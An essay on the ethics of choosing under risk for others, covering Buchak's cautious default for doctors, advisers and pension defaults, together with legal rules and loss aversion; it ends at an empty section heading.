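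Makins therefore says the doctor should follow the attitude to risk that the patient endorses on reflection. Suppose the first man acts on r(p) = p² but wishes he were risk-neutral. At a 15% chance of caseopathy, a doctor deciding for him should withhold the treatment, although he would have taken it. Makins draws support from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them. Peter Railton similarly held that a person's good is what he would want himself to want, which explains why a cigarette may not be good for a smoker who is trying to quit. Following the endorsed attitude also deals with the worry about habits, since people can have desires about their attitude to risk even if the attitude is not itself a desire.

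The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published several commentaries with the article. In *Reconsidering risk attitudes*, Ryan and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) doubt that doctors can reliably find out which attitudes their patients endorse, particularly when a patient is unconscious or doesn't want to discuss them. They also see no principled place to stop once attitudes about attitudes count, since a man might wish he were bolder and also wish he could accept his caution. Finally, they argue that the refinement is more paternalistic than Makins admits, because it treats a preference as autonomous only when someone has reflected on it, which people seldom do.

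This last objection is hard to answer if the cautious man is awake and asks for the treatment. A doctor who refused because the patient once said he wished he were less timid would be overruling a competent man on the basis of an attitude he only wishes he had. She could avoid this by following the attitude a patient shows unless she has good evidence that he rejects it. Even then, if he could still decide for himself, she would only remind him of what he had said. Under this rule, she would still defer to patients who have never thought about their attitude to risk. Makins (2023), in *Defending deference*, continues to write of deference to "reflectively endorsed risk attitudes", which sounds like a stronger requirement.

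Like the cautious man, many people with obsessive–compulsive disorder regard their own precautions as excessive. But one commentator cites recent research that leaves it unclear how far their attitudes to risk are irrational, and so whether a doctor deciding for them should set those attitudes aside. *Autonomy requires more curiosity and less deference to risk* (2023) argues that working with either level of attitude is difficult in mental health care generally and can be ethically fraught. It warns that a doctor intent on deferring may stop being curious about what the patient wants.

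Ghinea (2023), in *What about the reasonableness of patients' risk attitudes?*, presses a question that Makins leaves open. Makins accepts that people may make irrational choices about their own health, but doesn't claim to have shown that a proxy should make such choices for them. Another objection in the exchange is that medicine does more than satisfy preferences, so an objective measure of health might count against what a patient wants. This could matter a good deal if the patient undervalued his health, but it matters less in Makins's case, where all four patients agree about how bad disability is. An objective scale of health would give the doctor values of 10, 8 and 0 for the outcomes, but she would still have to decide how to trade a chance of one outcome against a chance of another.

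### Is caution something people value?

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma thinks the case for deference depends on what kind of attitude an attitude to risk is. To determine this, she considers the patient who would accept a certain loss of two years to avoid a 10% chance of losing eighteen. She asks whether he got everything he wanted if someone gambles on his behalf and he loses nothing.

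If the patient values safety for its own sake, he did not get everything he wanted. He lost no years of life, but for a time he lacked a security that mattered to him. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley defend a theory that allows for this, in which people have desires about chances as well as outcomes. If caution is only his way of pursuing years of life, as Buchak's theory implies, he got everything he wanted, though through a choice he wouldn't have made.

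Makins's arguments work well on the first theory. On the second, Thoma thinks the arguments from well-being fail, because a doctor who gambles within reasonable limits is still pursuing the patient's own ends. That leaves the argument from autonomy, and Thoma doubts that autonomy extends to every habit. For example, a shopper who always takes the left of two identical lettuces has no complaint if someone shopping for him takes the right one. An attitude to risk may matter more than such a habit, since it may be part of someone's character or, as Buchak and Dylan Murray have argued, something like a resolution about how to weigh good chances against bad ones. But a patient's reasons for keeping his own resolutions may not give his doctor a reason to follow them.

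The lettuce example makes deference seem less important than it is, because either lettuce makes the same salad, while treating a patient and withholding treatment can lead to very different lives. Someone's attitude to risk has to determine which dangers the patient runs. Because he will live with the result, he has a better claim than the doctor to decide, even if he values caution only as a means to other ends.

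Thoma also notes that a cautious person might be happy for someone bolder to act for him. A man can endorse caution in his own decisions and still want his surgeon to take chances, perhaps because he knows that fear affects his judgement but not hers. This suggests changing Makins's refinement so that the doctor asks how the patient wants other people to choose for him, rather than how he chooses or how he wishes he chose.

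Buchak has taken different positions on how a person's attitude to risk affects his interests. In *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximizing gambles can be rational and beneficial* (2016), she holds that there is no answer to which of two gambles is in someone's interests until we know his attitude to risk. Thoma reports that in 2021 Buchak and Jacob Nebel argued that when reasonable attitudes to risk lead to different rankings of two gambles, it is indeterminate which is better for a person, whatever his own attitude. On the later view, a doctor who treats a risk-neutral patient at a 15% chance of caseopathy hasn't done what is worse for him. If she has wronged him, it can only be by ignoring his say in the decision.

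### Bovens and the doctor's conscience

In *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects* (2014), Luc Bovens argues that a proxy need not follow the principal's attitude to risk, even when it is rational and she knows what it is. He observes that good people find it harder to gamble and lose for someone else than for themselves. Someone who loses his own gamble can take responsibility for it. A proxy may therefore tell the patient that she understands his wish to take the risk, and might take it herself if she were in his position, but can't have such a bad outcome "happen on my watch". Bovens thinks this extra caution is permissible but not obligatory.

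In *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*, Bovens discusses a finding by the economists Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi that mothers who are doctors are less likely than other mothers to have unscheduled caesareans. When a birth becomes difficult, continuing with a vaginal delivery may end very well or very badly, while a caesarean usually avoids the worst outcome but requires a longer recovery. Bovens suggests that obstetricians are quicker to operate on other mothers because they see themselves as making the decision for them, whereas when the patient is a fellow doctor, they see themselves as carrying out her decision.

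Caesareans also pay better, and mothers who are doctors may be harder to talk into an unnecessary one or less likely to sue. Bovens acknowledges that the difference disappears in hospitals that pay obstetricians a fixed salary, which favours the financial explanation. The example illustrates his position, but it is poor evidence that conscience motivates the obstetricians.

Thoma replies that the obvious way to take the proxy's distress into account is to count it among the outcomes. But then the proxy is no longer choosing purely on the patient's behalf, and Bovens wants to defend an attitude to risk, not a list of bad outcomes. He must therefore argue that the proxy may choose the attitude herself. Thoma asks why, in that case, the proxy may choose only a more cautious one. A proxy for someone in a desperate condition might say with equal feeling that she can't let him miss his one chance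 of a decent life on her watch.

Bovens's permission also lets the doctor choose an option that the patient values less. At a 15% chance of caseopathy, the risk-inclined patient values withholding treatment at 9.2 and treatment at 8. If the doctor treats him to ease her conscience, he loses 1.2 units by his own valuation. Her conscience deserves some protection, but she could usually protect it by handing the case to a colleague.

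### When is caution paternalistic?

Treating someone paternalistically means, roughly, replacing his judgement about his life with your own for his own good. The doctor does this if she knows that her patient is risk-inclined but treats him because she thinks safety is better for him, even if they agree about the odds and about how bad disability is. Bovens's obstetrician is slightly different because she acts partly for her own sake, but her patient still doesn't get to decide.

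If the doctor doesn't know the patient's attitude to risk, she has no judgement of his to override. She must still use some attitude, and any she chooses, whether cautious or risk neutral, will suit some patients and not others. The patient may not share the default's attitude, but since this is true of every alternative, it is no objection to the default. A critic would have to argue that the most cautious reasonable attitude is the wrong one to use.

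Makins's arguments give some support to that objection. If respecting a patient means coming as close as possible to his own decision, a doctor who is unsure of his attitude to risk should use her best estimate of it. The most cautious reasonable attitude is a bad estimate for most people. As Makins presents them, autonomy and beneficence both support Buchak's rule for known attitudes but not the default for unknown ones.

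A defender of the default needs a different idea of respect, in which a proxy respects someone by not exposing him to dangers he hasn't accepted. This idea treats dangers and lost opportunities differently, and Buchak tries to explain why with her argument from complaints. It is a moral view about what people owe each other, and some patients will reject it. In that sense the default does impose a value, but it imposes it on the doctor's conduct, and a patient who rejects the value can free her from it by telling her which risks he would take.

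The charge of paternalism is therefore fairly weak when the patient can speak and the doctor has asked, but stronger when the doctor hasn't asked. A doctor who likes to play safe could avoid finding out what her patients think, choose cautiously for them, and still follow the Risk Principle. Unlike the deferential view, Buchak's principle doesn't require her to take reasonable steps to find out, and it would be much easier to defend if it did.

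### HIV cure studies and the right to take bad odds

Doctors in the United Kingdom must discuss the options with a competent patient and get his consent, so Makins's doctor would normally decide which treatments to put forward rather than choose one for him. Sarela's legal commentary on Makins, *Deference to patients' risk attitudes is contingent on medical norms* (2023), starts from this point. The courts already take some account of a patient's own attitude when they decide which risks a doctor had to disclose. *Ten years on*, a guide to the law since the *Montgomery* judgment of 2015, cites a mother who valued a vaginal birth enough to accept the dangers to herself and her baby, and patients whose stoicism made a risk of lasting pain less important to them.

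Clinical trials raise the question of what others may stop a willing person from doing. Some early studies of possible HIV cures appear to offer volunteers poor medical odds, and Buchak asks why anyone joins. A volunteer might value helping science or taking a stand against the disease, so that even a failed trial is worth something to him. He might overestimate his chances, or he might understand the odds and give extra weight to the possibility of a good outcome. Buchak argues that joining for this last reason can be rational.

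Suppose a trial offers a 5% chance of a benefit worth 10 and otherwise causes side effects worth −1. Staying out is worth 0. The trial's expected utility is 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.45, so a rule that allowed only trials with positive expected utility would forbid it. Its risk-weighted value is −1 + 11 × r(0.05), which is positive if r(0.05) is above about 0.09. Buchak doesn't think it is bad for a person to care twice as much about the best case as about the worst. A volunteer with r(p) = p^0.585, who gives the better half of the outcomes twice the weight of the worse half, values the trial at about +0.9.

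The researchers need to know which of these reasons motivates a volunteer. Buchak suggests asking people about hypothetical trade-offs involving health, since attitudes to money may differ. For example, someone who doesn't know whether he has HIV could say how long a bout of flu-like symptoms he would accept if uninfected in exchange for fewer daily pills if infected. Suppose two people dislike the symptoms as much as each other, and likewise the pills, but one would accept two months of symptoms and the other only two weeks. The first is more risk-avoidant, because he gives up more in the good case to improve the bad one. Researchers could also watch volunteers make simple choices, or ask which risks they have taken in the past year and whether they endorse taking them.

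An ethics committee has to approve a trial before it knows who will volunteer. If it applied the Risk Principle's default, it would reject every trial that some reasonable person would find too risky, including this one, which the default values at almost −1. Buchak recommends that the committee instead ask whether some reasonable people would take part, and that researchers then screen out volunteers who are too risk-avoidant for the trial to be worthwhile to them. She thinks current practice can fail bold people by keeping them out of trials that are in their interests, and may fail timid people by letting them in because a hypothetical reasonable person would accept the odds.

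These two standards are compatible because the committee isn't choosing for anyone. A volunteer who dislikes the odds can decline to take part, whereas an unconscious patient cannot refuse what his proxy chooses. So a sister who knew nothing of her brother's attitude to risk could not enrol him in this trial under the Risk Principle, though the committee would be right to let him enrol himself. The proxy also has to judge how cautious a reasonable person can be, while the committee has to judge the most risk a reasonable person could accept.

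Buchak considers the objection that a chooser should defer only to people more cautious than herself. On this view, she may choose something safer for them than she would for herself, but may not expose anyone to a risk she wouldn't take, even if he wants to take it. Buchak answers that a proxy who removes the chance of a bad result also removes the chance of a good one, and can't justify this to someone who doesn't want that trade. The same answer applies to Bovens. It also counts somewhat against the cautious default, since a proxy who chooses cautiously for a stranger removes the chance of a good result without knowing whether he would want her to.

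The researcher knows more medicine than the volunteer, so she can explain how likely each result is, but that knowledge doesn't determine whether he should take the gamble. She may also object that, with a hundred volunteers, she can predict a total loss of about 45 units. Buchak replies that no volunteer experiences the average, and that how each person fares is what matters. But Buchak concedes that the wider effects on research and society need more thought, particularly if the volunteers come mostly from groups that are more willing to take risks, as men tend to be.

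### Patients who cannot decide

For a patient who lacks the capacity to decide, law and medical ethics offer two main standards. Under substituted judgement, which is common in the United States, the proxy tries to make the decision the patient would have made. Under the best-interests standard, the proxy does what is best for the patient. In *Clarifying and defending the endorsed life approach to surrogate decision-making*, Phillips and Wendler think substituted judgement has practical and theoretical problems, and defend an alternative.

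Substituted judgement is the legal version of the deferential view. If the unconscious patient would have declined the treatment at a 15% chance of caseopathy, his proxy should decline it. This standard gives no reason to prefer caution as such, and no answer when nobody knows what he would have decided. Courts and doctors then usually turn to his best interests.

The best-interests standard could include almost any attitude to risk, depending on how the law defines best interests. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, combines deference with paternalism. Under it, an unwise decision does not by itself show that someone lacks capacity. If he does lack it, whoever acts for him must consider his past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced his decision. A valid advance decision to refuse a treatment is binding if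 it applies to the situation. Otherwise his wishes count heavily but don't settle the matter. In *Aintree v James* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the purpose of the best-interests test is to consider things from the patient's point of view, though his wishes need not prevail.

The Act allows a proxy to defer to a patient's attitude to risk, as shown by his values and past choices, but does not require it. Nor does it tell her to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude when his own is unknown. One of its principles can even favour the bolder option, because it requires the proxy to consider, before acting, whether she could achieve the purpose in a way that restricts the person's freedom less. If an elderly woman wants to go home but might fall there, this principle is a reason against placing her in a nursing home, even if she would be safer there. In a 2007 case, Mr Justice Munby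 warned against trying to avoid every risk regardless of the consequences, and questioned the value of making people safer if it only made them miserable.

English law comes closest to a cautious default in its strong presumption that staying alive is in a person's interests. But this presumption is about an outcome: it favours keeping an unconscious patient alive over letting him die. It doesn't settle whether to accept a certain loss of two years or a 10% chance of losing eighteen, because both treatments are ways of keeping him alive. A doctor who applied Buchak's default to that choice would be using a rule that isn't in the Act.

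Without guidance, doctors may well supply risk attitudes of their own. *Medical decision‐making under risk and uncertainty* cites research in which risk-averse doctors were more likely than risk-seeking ones to admit patients with acute chest pain. Nebout, Cavillon and Ventelou (2018), in *Comparing GPs’ risk attitudes for their own health and for their patients’*, found French family doctors less willing to take risks with their patients' health than with their own.

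### What counts as knowing?

Whether a proxy should defer to the patient or use the cautious default depends on whether she knows his attitude to risk, and she will rarely be certain of it if he is unconscious. His family can describe what he was like, but their evidence is often ambiguous. If he always refused pills, he may have been willing to risk illness, or he may have hated side effects. The first is an attitude to risk and the second is a fact about his utilities, and they can support different treatments when the odds change.

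Software may soon provide more evidence of what an incapacitated patient would choose. A patient preference predictor would estimate this from the choices of people who resemble him. Newer proposals are to train a language model on the patient's own writing, so that the estimate would also draw on what he has said.

On Buchak's view, a majority can't settle which risks a proxy may take, and this counts against relying on the first kind of predictor. Suppose a predictor shows that 90% of patients like this one are risk-neutral and that the rest have the default attitude. Imagine a thousand such patients, each with a 15% chance of caseopathy. If doctors withhold the treatment from all of them, 150 become disabled, and about 15 of those would have wanted the treatment. If doctors treat everyone, nobody becomes disabled, but 765 people without caseopathy suffer side effects from a treatment they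 would have declined.

Buchak would presumably give special weight to the 15. Each could complain that a doctor, relying on what other people would accept, exposed him to a danger he would have refused. Evidence about the individual may not avoid this complaint. If sisters describe their brothers' attitudes correctly nine times in ten, doctors who rely on sisters will make as many mistakes as doctors who rely on the predictor. A patient who ends up disabled may not see why it should matter that the sister's evidence is about him and the predictor's is about people like him. A model trained on twenty years of his letters would fall somewhere between the two kinds of evidence.

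Under the Risk Principle, a small change in the evidence can also greatly change what the doctor must do. If her evidence about this patient's attitude to risk falls just short of knowledge, she must treat if caseopathy is more than 8% likely, but with slightly more evidence she must wait until it is more than 20% likely. She could avoid this jump by weighting each possible attitude by its probability, but then the views of a large enough majority would decide the matter, which Buchak rejects. A compromise would be to demand stronger evidence when a mistake would be worse for a cautious patient. The proxy could then act on a family's impressions when the danger was a week of nausea, but insist on something like a written statement when it was permanent disability.

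Even with better predictions, the proxy would still have to decide how to use them. Mainz (2022) raises an "objection from higher-order preferences" against preference predictors, and considers it at least as powerful as earlier objections from autonomy, though perhaps not strong enough to justify rejecting the predictors. The problem could also arise with attitudes to risk. Makins's cautious patient wished he could stop choosing the safe treatment, but a predictor trained on his past choices would recommend it every time.

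Choices in the data may also rest on mistakes. If many past patients joined a risky trial because they overestimated their chances, a predictor trained on their choices would enrol an unconscious patient because of the same mistake. Answers to Buchak's questions for HIV volunteers would be better training data than records of past choices, because the questions separate what people value from what they believe and how they weigh risks.

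## A financial adviser and a pension saver: the cost of forgone gains

A doctor with an unconscious patient often has to act before she can learn his attitude to risk, but a financial adviser can usually wait until she has learned her client's. Suppose that a 25-year-old client asks her where to invest $10,000 until he is 65. She knows his income, debts and plans, but not how much risk he would accept. Under the Risk Principle, she should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude, although most financial regulation says she should ask him.

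### What an adviser has to ask

In the European Union, the main law is MiFID II, the 2014 directive on markets in financial instruments. Before an adviser recommends an investment, Article 25 requires her to find out about the client's knowledge and experience, his financial situation (including his ability to bear losses) and his objectives (including his risk tolerance). If she doesn't get this information, Article 54 of a 2017 delegated regulation bars the firm from recommending anything.

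The directive treats ability to bear losses and risk tolerance as separate matters, much as Buchak's theory separates utilities from the risk function. The same loss is worse for a client who would lose his home than for one with other savings, which is a difference in utility. Two clients who could bear a loss equally well may still disagree about whether a good chance of growth is worth the risk. The questionnaires that firms use don't always distinguish the two. A client who says he would sell after a 20% fall may be short of money, may give bad cases extra weight, or may hate to see his balance go down.

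Since 2020, Regulation Best Interest has governed brokers in the United States who advise ordinary customers. A broker must have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest, given his investment profile, which includes his age, time horizon and risk tolerance. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, has a similar list in its Rule 2111, which now applies mainly to recommendations outside Regulation Best Interest. The American rules are looser than the European one, because a broker who has made reasonable efforts to obtain this information may go ahead without one item if the rest is enough. But if the choice between a cash fund and shares depends on the customer's risk tolerance, she would struggle to show a reasonable basis without knowing it.

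An adviser who lacks this information can therefore ask for it, and decline to advise if she gets no answer, instead of guessing or using the cautious default. This adds a duty to find out, which the Risk Principle lacks. It also makes the default unnecessary in many cases, since a client who wants advice has a good reason to answer.

For couples and other groups, European guidance comes close to Buchak's default. If the members can't agree whose information the firm should use, the European Securities and Markets Authority advises the firm to take the most prudent approach, which includes going by the person with the most conservative objectives. The firm may instead adopt a policy of not advising in such cases.

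If the adviser declines to make a recommendation, she avoids choosing badly, but her client may still lose out. If he never answers, his $10,000 probably stays in the bank, just as it would if she had applied a very cautious default and recommended cash. He can still change his mind or invest without advice, so the responsibility is more clearly his. If he does neither for forty years, he misses all the gains he would have missed under the cautious default, although nobody decided that caution was right for him.

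### Savers who never choose a fund

An employer that runs a pension plan can't decline to choose for its workers. In a 401(k), the main kind of workplace pension in the United States, part of a worker's pay goes into his own account and he picks from a menu of funds. Some workers never pick, particularly if the employer enrolled them automatically, so the employer has to choose where their money is invested.

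Since 2007 the federal government has encouraged employers to put it into a "qualified default investment alternative". The rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) allow four main types:

| Type of default | How the level of risk is set |
|---|---|
| Target-date fund | By age, retirement date or life expectancy, with less risk as the saver gets older |
| Managed account | In the same way, by a manager who spreads the money over the plan's funds |
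| Balanced fund | At one level that suits the plan's members as a whole |
| Capital-preservation fund | Low risk throughout, but it qualifies for only 120 days after the saver's first contribution |

Managers of the first three types of fund must hold a mix of shares and bonds and diversify to minimize the risk of large losses. They don't have to consider any individual saver's risk tolerance. The manager of a balanced fund doesn't have to consider a saver's age either.

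The employer must tell savers in advance where their money will go, remind them every year, and let them move it at least once every three months. In return, the law treats a saver who makes no choice as if he had exercised control over his account, so he can't hold the employer liable for losses that result from the default. The employer must still choose and monitor the fund prudently. On Buchak's view, a proxy may take a bolder risk for someone if she knows that he would accept it, or perhaps if he consents. The law's treatment of the saver doesn't show that he would accept the risk or that he has consented to it, so any justification for investing in shares has to come from the risk itself.

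The insurance and stable-value industries lobbied for capital-preservation funds to count as permanent defaults. According to Mondaq's *Stable value funds are not qualified default investment alternatives*, the government refused because an account holding only such funds would earn less over the long term and make an adequate retirement income less likely. Employers may still use these funds as defaults, but they give up the special protection from liability if they do. The Department of Labor's *Default Investment Alternatives Under Participant Directed Individual Account Plans* (2007) accepts that the funds may be prudent for some savers.

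That protection matters because fear of liability had made employers cautious. Surveys cited by the Department found that between 21% and 41% of plans put default money entirely into capital-preservation funds. The Department expected more of these plans to include shares once the legal risk was lower. Employers had more to fear from a saver who lost money in shares than from one whose cash fund barely grew, and the Department judged that the resulting caution was bad for savers. This bears on Buchak's defence of the asymmetry between risks and precautions, which appeals to the complaints people actually make and accept. People's readiness to excuse a cautious proxy may show only that forgone gains are hard to notice.

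The Department projected that by 2034 the rule, together with new laws on automatic enrolment, would add between $70 billion and $134 billion to retirement accounts. Most of this would come from people saving more, and only $5 billion to $7 billion from better investment returns from the new defaults.

Some people would lose. In the lower projection, 1.6 million people over 65 would gain $1.3 billion a year in pension income, or about $810 each, while 0.6 million would lose $0.3 billion, or $500 each. Suppose a saver is equally likely to be any of these people. He then has about a 73% chance of gaining $810 a year and a 27% chance of losing $500. With the function p^2.585, which fits Buchak's five-to-one limit, r(0.73) is about 0.44, and the default values this gamble at

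−500 + 0.44 × 1,310 ≈ +76

The higher projection gives +86, so even a very cautious proxy would accept the policy, though only narrowly. Some people lose much more than $500, which the averages don't reflect, and some of the losses are unrelated to shares. For example, a worker might accept a low automatic contribution when he would otherwise have chosen a higher one.

Olivia Mitchell and Stephen Utkus found that savers in plans that added target-date funds held more shares, less cash and less stock in their own employer. They estimated that low-cost target-date funds could raise retirement wealth by as much as 50% over thirty years. That estimate depends on future share returns. Recorded losses in 2008 averaged about 24% among funds for people retiring in 2010, and ranged from about 9% to 41%.

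The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026. Meanwhile, the debate has moved further from cash. A 2025 executive order called for wider access to alternative assets, such as private equity, in workplace pensions. In response, the Department of Labor's 2026 proposed rule, *Fiduciary Duties In Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives*, would offer employers a safe harbour when they select funds for a plan, including mixed funds that hold such assets.

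### When the cautious default accepts shares

These rules conflict with the idea that a proxy should always choose the safest option for a stranger. Whether they conflict with the Risk Principle depends on how much the risky option offers, which may be a great deal over forty years. In that time, $10,000 grows to about $14,900 at 1% a year and to about $70,400 at 5%.

Shares don't return a steady 5%, so suppose that a share fund has a three-in-four chance each year of gaining 12% and a one-in-four chance of losing 16%, whatever happened the year before. Its average return is 5%. A cash fund returns 1% for certain. All returns are after inflation. The next table uses the function p^2.585 again and, for now, assumes that every dollar is equally valuable.

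| Years until the money is needed | Cash fund | Shares, to a risk-neutral saver | Shares, under the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,100 | $10,500 | $9,700 |
| 5 | $10,500 | $12,800 | $10,300 |
| 10 | $11,000 | $16,300 | $11,900 |
| 40 | $14,900 | $70,400 | $35,300 |

A risk-neutral saver prefers shares at every horizon. Under the default, the adviser chooses cash for horizons of up to about six years and shares for longer ones. Over a single year, shares have a 25% chance of a loss, and the default gives that loss more than half the total weight. Over forty years, shares would leave the saver behind the cash fund only if at least fifteen years were bad, which has a chance of about 5%. Ten bad years is the most likely number and would leave him with $52,400.

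An extra dollar is usually worth less to someone who already has a lot, which counts against shares because their best results are so large. Suppose each doubling of the final sum adds the same utility. Under the default, forty years in shares is then worth as much as a certain $29,100, still almost twice what the cash fund pays. The default switches from cash to shares at about nine years instead of six.

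A more serious worry is that bad years may not be independent. An economy can stagnate for decades, and nobody knows that shares will average 5% in future. Suppose that shares will either grow by 5% in each of the forty years or fall by 1% in each, which would turn $10,000 into $6,700. Under the default, a proxy accepts shares unless the chance of stagnation is above about 55% if every dollar counts equally, or about 34% if every doubling counts equally. A proxy who used maximin would refuse shares however small the chance, because $6,700 is less than $14,900.

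The Risk Principle therefore allows shares for a 25-year-old even on quite pessimistic assumptions, and can even require them. For someone who will spend all his savings next year, it requires cash. A target-date fund, which becomes safer with age, roughly follows this pattern. But a balanced fund can hold the same mix for a worker of 64 as for one of 25, so the rule may permit a fund that Buchak's principle forbids for the older worker. With the returns above, a fund split equally between shares and cash would gain 6.5% or lose 7.5% over one year. Under the default, that is worth about $9,900, less than the $10,100 from cash. The conflict is smaller if the worker won't need most of the money until he is 80.

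The Risk Principle also differs from the federal rule in that it would require a safer fund for a silent saver whom the employer knew to be unusually timid. In practice, an employer seldom knows this about someone who has never looked at the menu of funds, and the saver can move his money if he wants to.

The table also shows a problem for the Risk Principle, which doesn't determine whether an adviser should consider one year at a time or the whole period. An adviser who considered one year at a time would choose cash every year, because under the default, the next year in shares is always worth less than the next year in the cash fund. Her client would have $14,900 after forty years. An adviser who considered the whole period would choose shares at the start, even though both advisers apply the same attitude to the same investments.

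For a pension, the longer period is easier to defend, because the saver can't spend the money before he retires and has no reason to care about each year's result for its own sake. Zhao's argument from a long series of rescues, which was weak for a patient who faces a single gamble, is stronger here because the saver receives the results of all forty gambles himself.

### A missed gain and a loss

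Suppose an adviser keeps her young client's savings in cash and shares do well. At 65 he has $14,900 when he might have had $70,400. His balance never fell, but he may be unable to repair his roof or visit his grandchildren. This is the basis of the objection that forgone gains can harm a person as much as losses. The missing $55,500 limits his life equally whether he lost it or never gained it.

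This is a strong objection to any rule under which a proxy answers only for losses. The provisions on investing pension money in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) already reject such a rule, since they require a fiduciary to consider the opportunity for gain as well as the risk of loss. Buchak's theory rejects it too. In the part of the 2017 article on justice between people, Buchak writes that what needs justifying is a "disappointment", the difference between what someone has and what he could have had under another arrangement.

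This doesn't automatically favour cash for the adviser. If she chooses cash and shares grow at 5%, her client ends up with $55,500 less than shares would have paid. If she chooses shares and they shrink to $6,700, he ends up with only $8,200 less than cash would have paid. Even with five times the weight, the second shortfall counts as $41,000, which is still less than $55,500, so at even odds she should choose shares.

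The objection has more force where the possible gain is smaller. At even odds, a proxy who follows the default must refuse to risk $1,000 for a gain of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $1,500 on average. An adviser who regularly turned down such chances would probably leave most of her clients much poorer. Buchak can reply that the client's $4,000 counts for less because it comes in the better case, and that under the theory a loss avoided in that case would also count for less. A critic may accept this and still ask why the better case should count for so little when the client has never said so. For investments of this size, complaints about missed gains are at least as easy to understand as complaints about losses, and the five-to-one limit needs a defence that doesn't depend on the fear of losing money.

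This is why it matters to separate risk avoidance from loss aversion. A loss-averse person compares each outcome with a reference point, often what he has now, and minds falling below it more than he enjoys rising above it by the same amount. Risk-weighted expected utility has no reference point. An outcome's weight depends on its probability and on how it ranks among the option's other possible outcomes.

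An example shows how far the two can diverge. A client can have $14,900 for certain or an even chance of $10,000 or $22,000. Suppose a loss-averse client counts each dollar below his reference point twice and is otherwise risk-neutral.

| Reference point | Value of $14,900 for certain | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000, the amount he paid in | +4,900 | +6,000 | Gamble |
| $14,900, the amount he could be sure of | 0 | −1,350 | Certain sum |
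| $22,000, the amount a colleague made | −14,200 | −12,000 | Gamble |

His choice changes twice, although the sums and odds stay the same. Someone with the default attitude values the gamble at 10,000 + 12,000/6 = $12,000 and takes the certain sum in every row. A risk-neutral person values it at $16,000 and always gambles.

People may combine both tendencies. Prospect theory, the best-known account of how people actually choose, includes reference points, and Jonker's *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics* (2020) cites survey evidence that the theory predicts attitudes to risk in both rich and poor countries. Losses also seem to affect how people choose for others. Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) describes a review by Pavel Atanasov in which people were more cautious for others than for themselves when losses were possible, but not when every outcome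 was a gain. If the feeling that a proxy should be careful with strangers comes mainly from loss aversion, it supports a rule against causing losses better than Buchak's default.

The distinction affects which questions the adviser should ask. If she asks how the client would feel about a 20% fall, she sets his current balance as the reference point and may treat his loss aversion as a measure of his risk tolerance. She could instead show him the range of incomes he might have at 65 under each plan and ask which range he prefers. His answer would be better evidence of the trade-off she should respect under the Risk Principle. If he still hates to see his balance fall, that distress harms him during the forty years, and she can count it among the outcomes.

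### When the safe option is bad

So far the safe option has been tolerable, but for some clients it isn't. Suppose a woman of 60 has $10,000 and will lose her home in five years unless she can raise $20,000. A safe account would leave her with about $10,500. A speculative investment would give her a small chance of $20,000 and otherwise leave her with $5,000. Her adviser has to choose for her without knowing her attitude to risk.

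Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that a proxy may sometimes choose the riskier option for another person even if it has the lower expected utility. The proxy needs a justification that the person can accept however the gamble turns out, and Hecht thinks this is easier to find when a vulnerable person has only bad options. In the version that Thoma discusses in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, the gamble must offer a chance of the minimally decent life that everyone is entitled to. Hecht means the argument to apply when the person's attitude to risk is unknown, so it opposes Buchak's default.

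If the gamble fails, the adviser can tell the woman that she would have lost her home anyway and that this was the only way to save it. That is a better justification than most failed gambles have, but she also has $5,000 less to start again with.

Suppose keeping the home is worth 10, losing it with $10,500 left is worth 2, and losing it with $5,000 left is worth 1. If p is the chance of success, the gamble is worth 1 + 9 × r(p), so it beats the safe account, which is worth 2, when r(p) is above 1/9. A risk-neutral chooser would take the gamble if p is above 11%, but the default requires p to be above 43%, so they disagree when p is between 11% and 43%.

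At a 20% chance of success, ordinary expected utility already favours the gamble, by 2.8 to 2. The default values the gamble at only 1.14 and so requires the adviser to let the woman lose her home. Many people would find this hard to accept, and they can reject it without Hecht's more radical view, simply by giving the home its full value and being less cautious than Buchak's limit. Chances below 11% test Hecht's own claim, because the adviser would then be taking a gamble that isn't worth taking on average, for someone who never asked her to.

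Jonker reaches a more cautious conclusion from cases in which a powerful organization exposes poor people to risk, such as an agency that funds a dam or a company that opens a factory. Jonker's first requirement is that those who bear the risk take part in the decision where they can. An organization that merely asks about their attitudes may get unreliable answers. Workers competing for jobs may pretend to accept dangers they fear, and a community that needs funds may understate its worries to make its project more attractive. A desperate client could likewise exaggerate her tolerance for risk if she thought an adviser would otherwise refuse to help.

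If participation is impossible or unreliable, Jonker applies what he calls the Vulnerability Veto. When two options have the same expected effect on well-being, the decision-maker must choose the one with the better worst case for the vulnerable. She may still take the riskier option if she expects it to do more good on average or has another reason to prefer it. Jonker leaves open how to weigh such reasons.

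The Veto is therefore much weaker than Buchak's default, even though it is meant for people with the most to lose. In the woman's case, it requires the safe account when the chance of success is 11% and the two options are equally good on average. At 20%, it doesn't forbid the gamble. Jonker and Hecht could both allow it, while Buchak's default would forbid it. Jonker and Hecht are likely to disagree only at about 11% and below, and even there Jonker allows for other reasons, which might include a last chance of a decent life.

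Jonker and Hecht also have different people in mind. Jonker calls someone vulnerable if a bad shock would push her into poverty, so the typical case is someone just above the poverty line. Hecht's argument concerns someone whom the safe option would leave below it. An adviser who cared a great deal about whether clients end up above the line would protect the first person's savings and might gamble with the second person's, with the same attitude to risk in both cases.

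The line doesn't settle every case, because poverty can also get worse. Jonker points to research on shocks whose effects last for years and may trap people in chronic poverty. If losing another $5,000 would leave the woman on the street instead of in a rented room, the value of the failed gamble might be −6 instead of 1. A risk-neutral adviser would then need a 50% chance of success, and one who followed the default would need about 76%.

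## Experiments on how people choose for others

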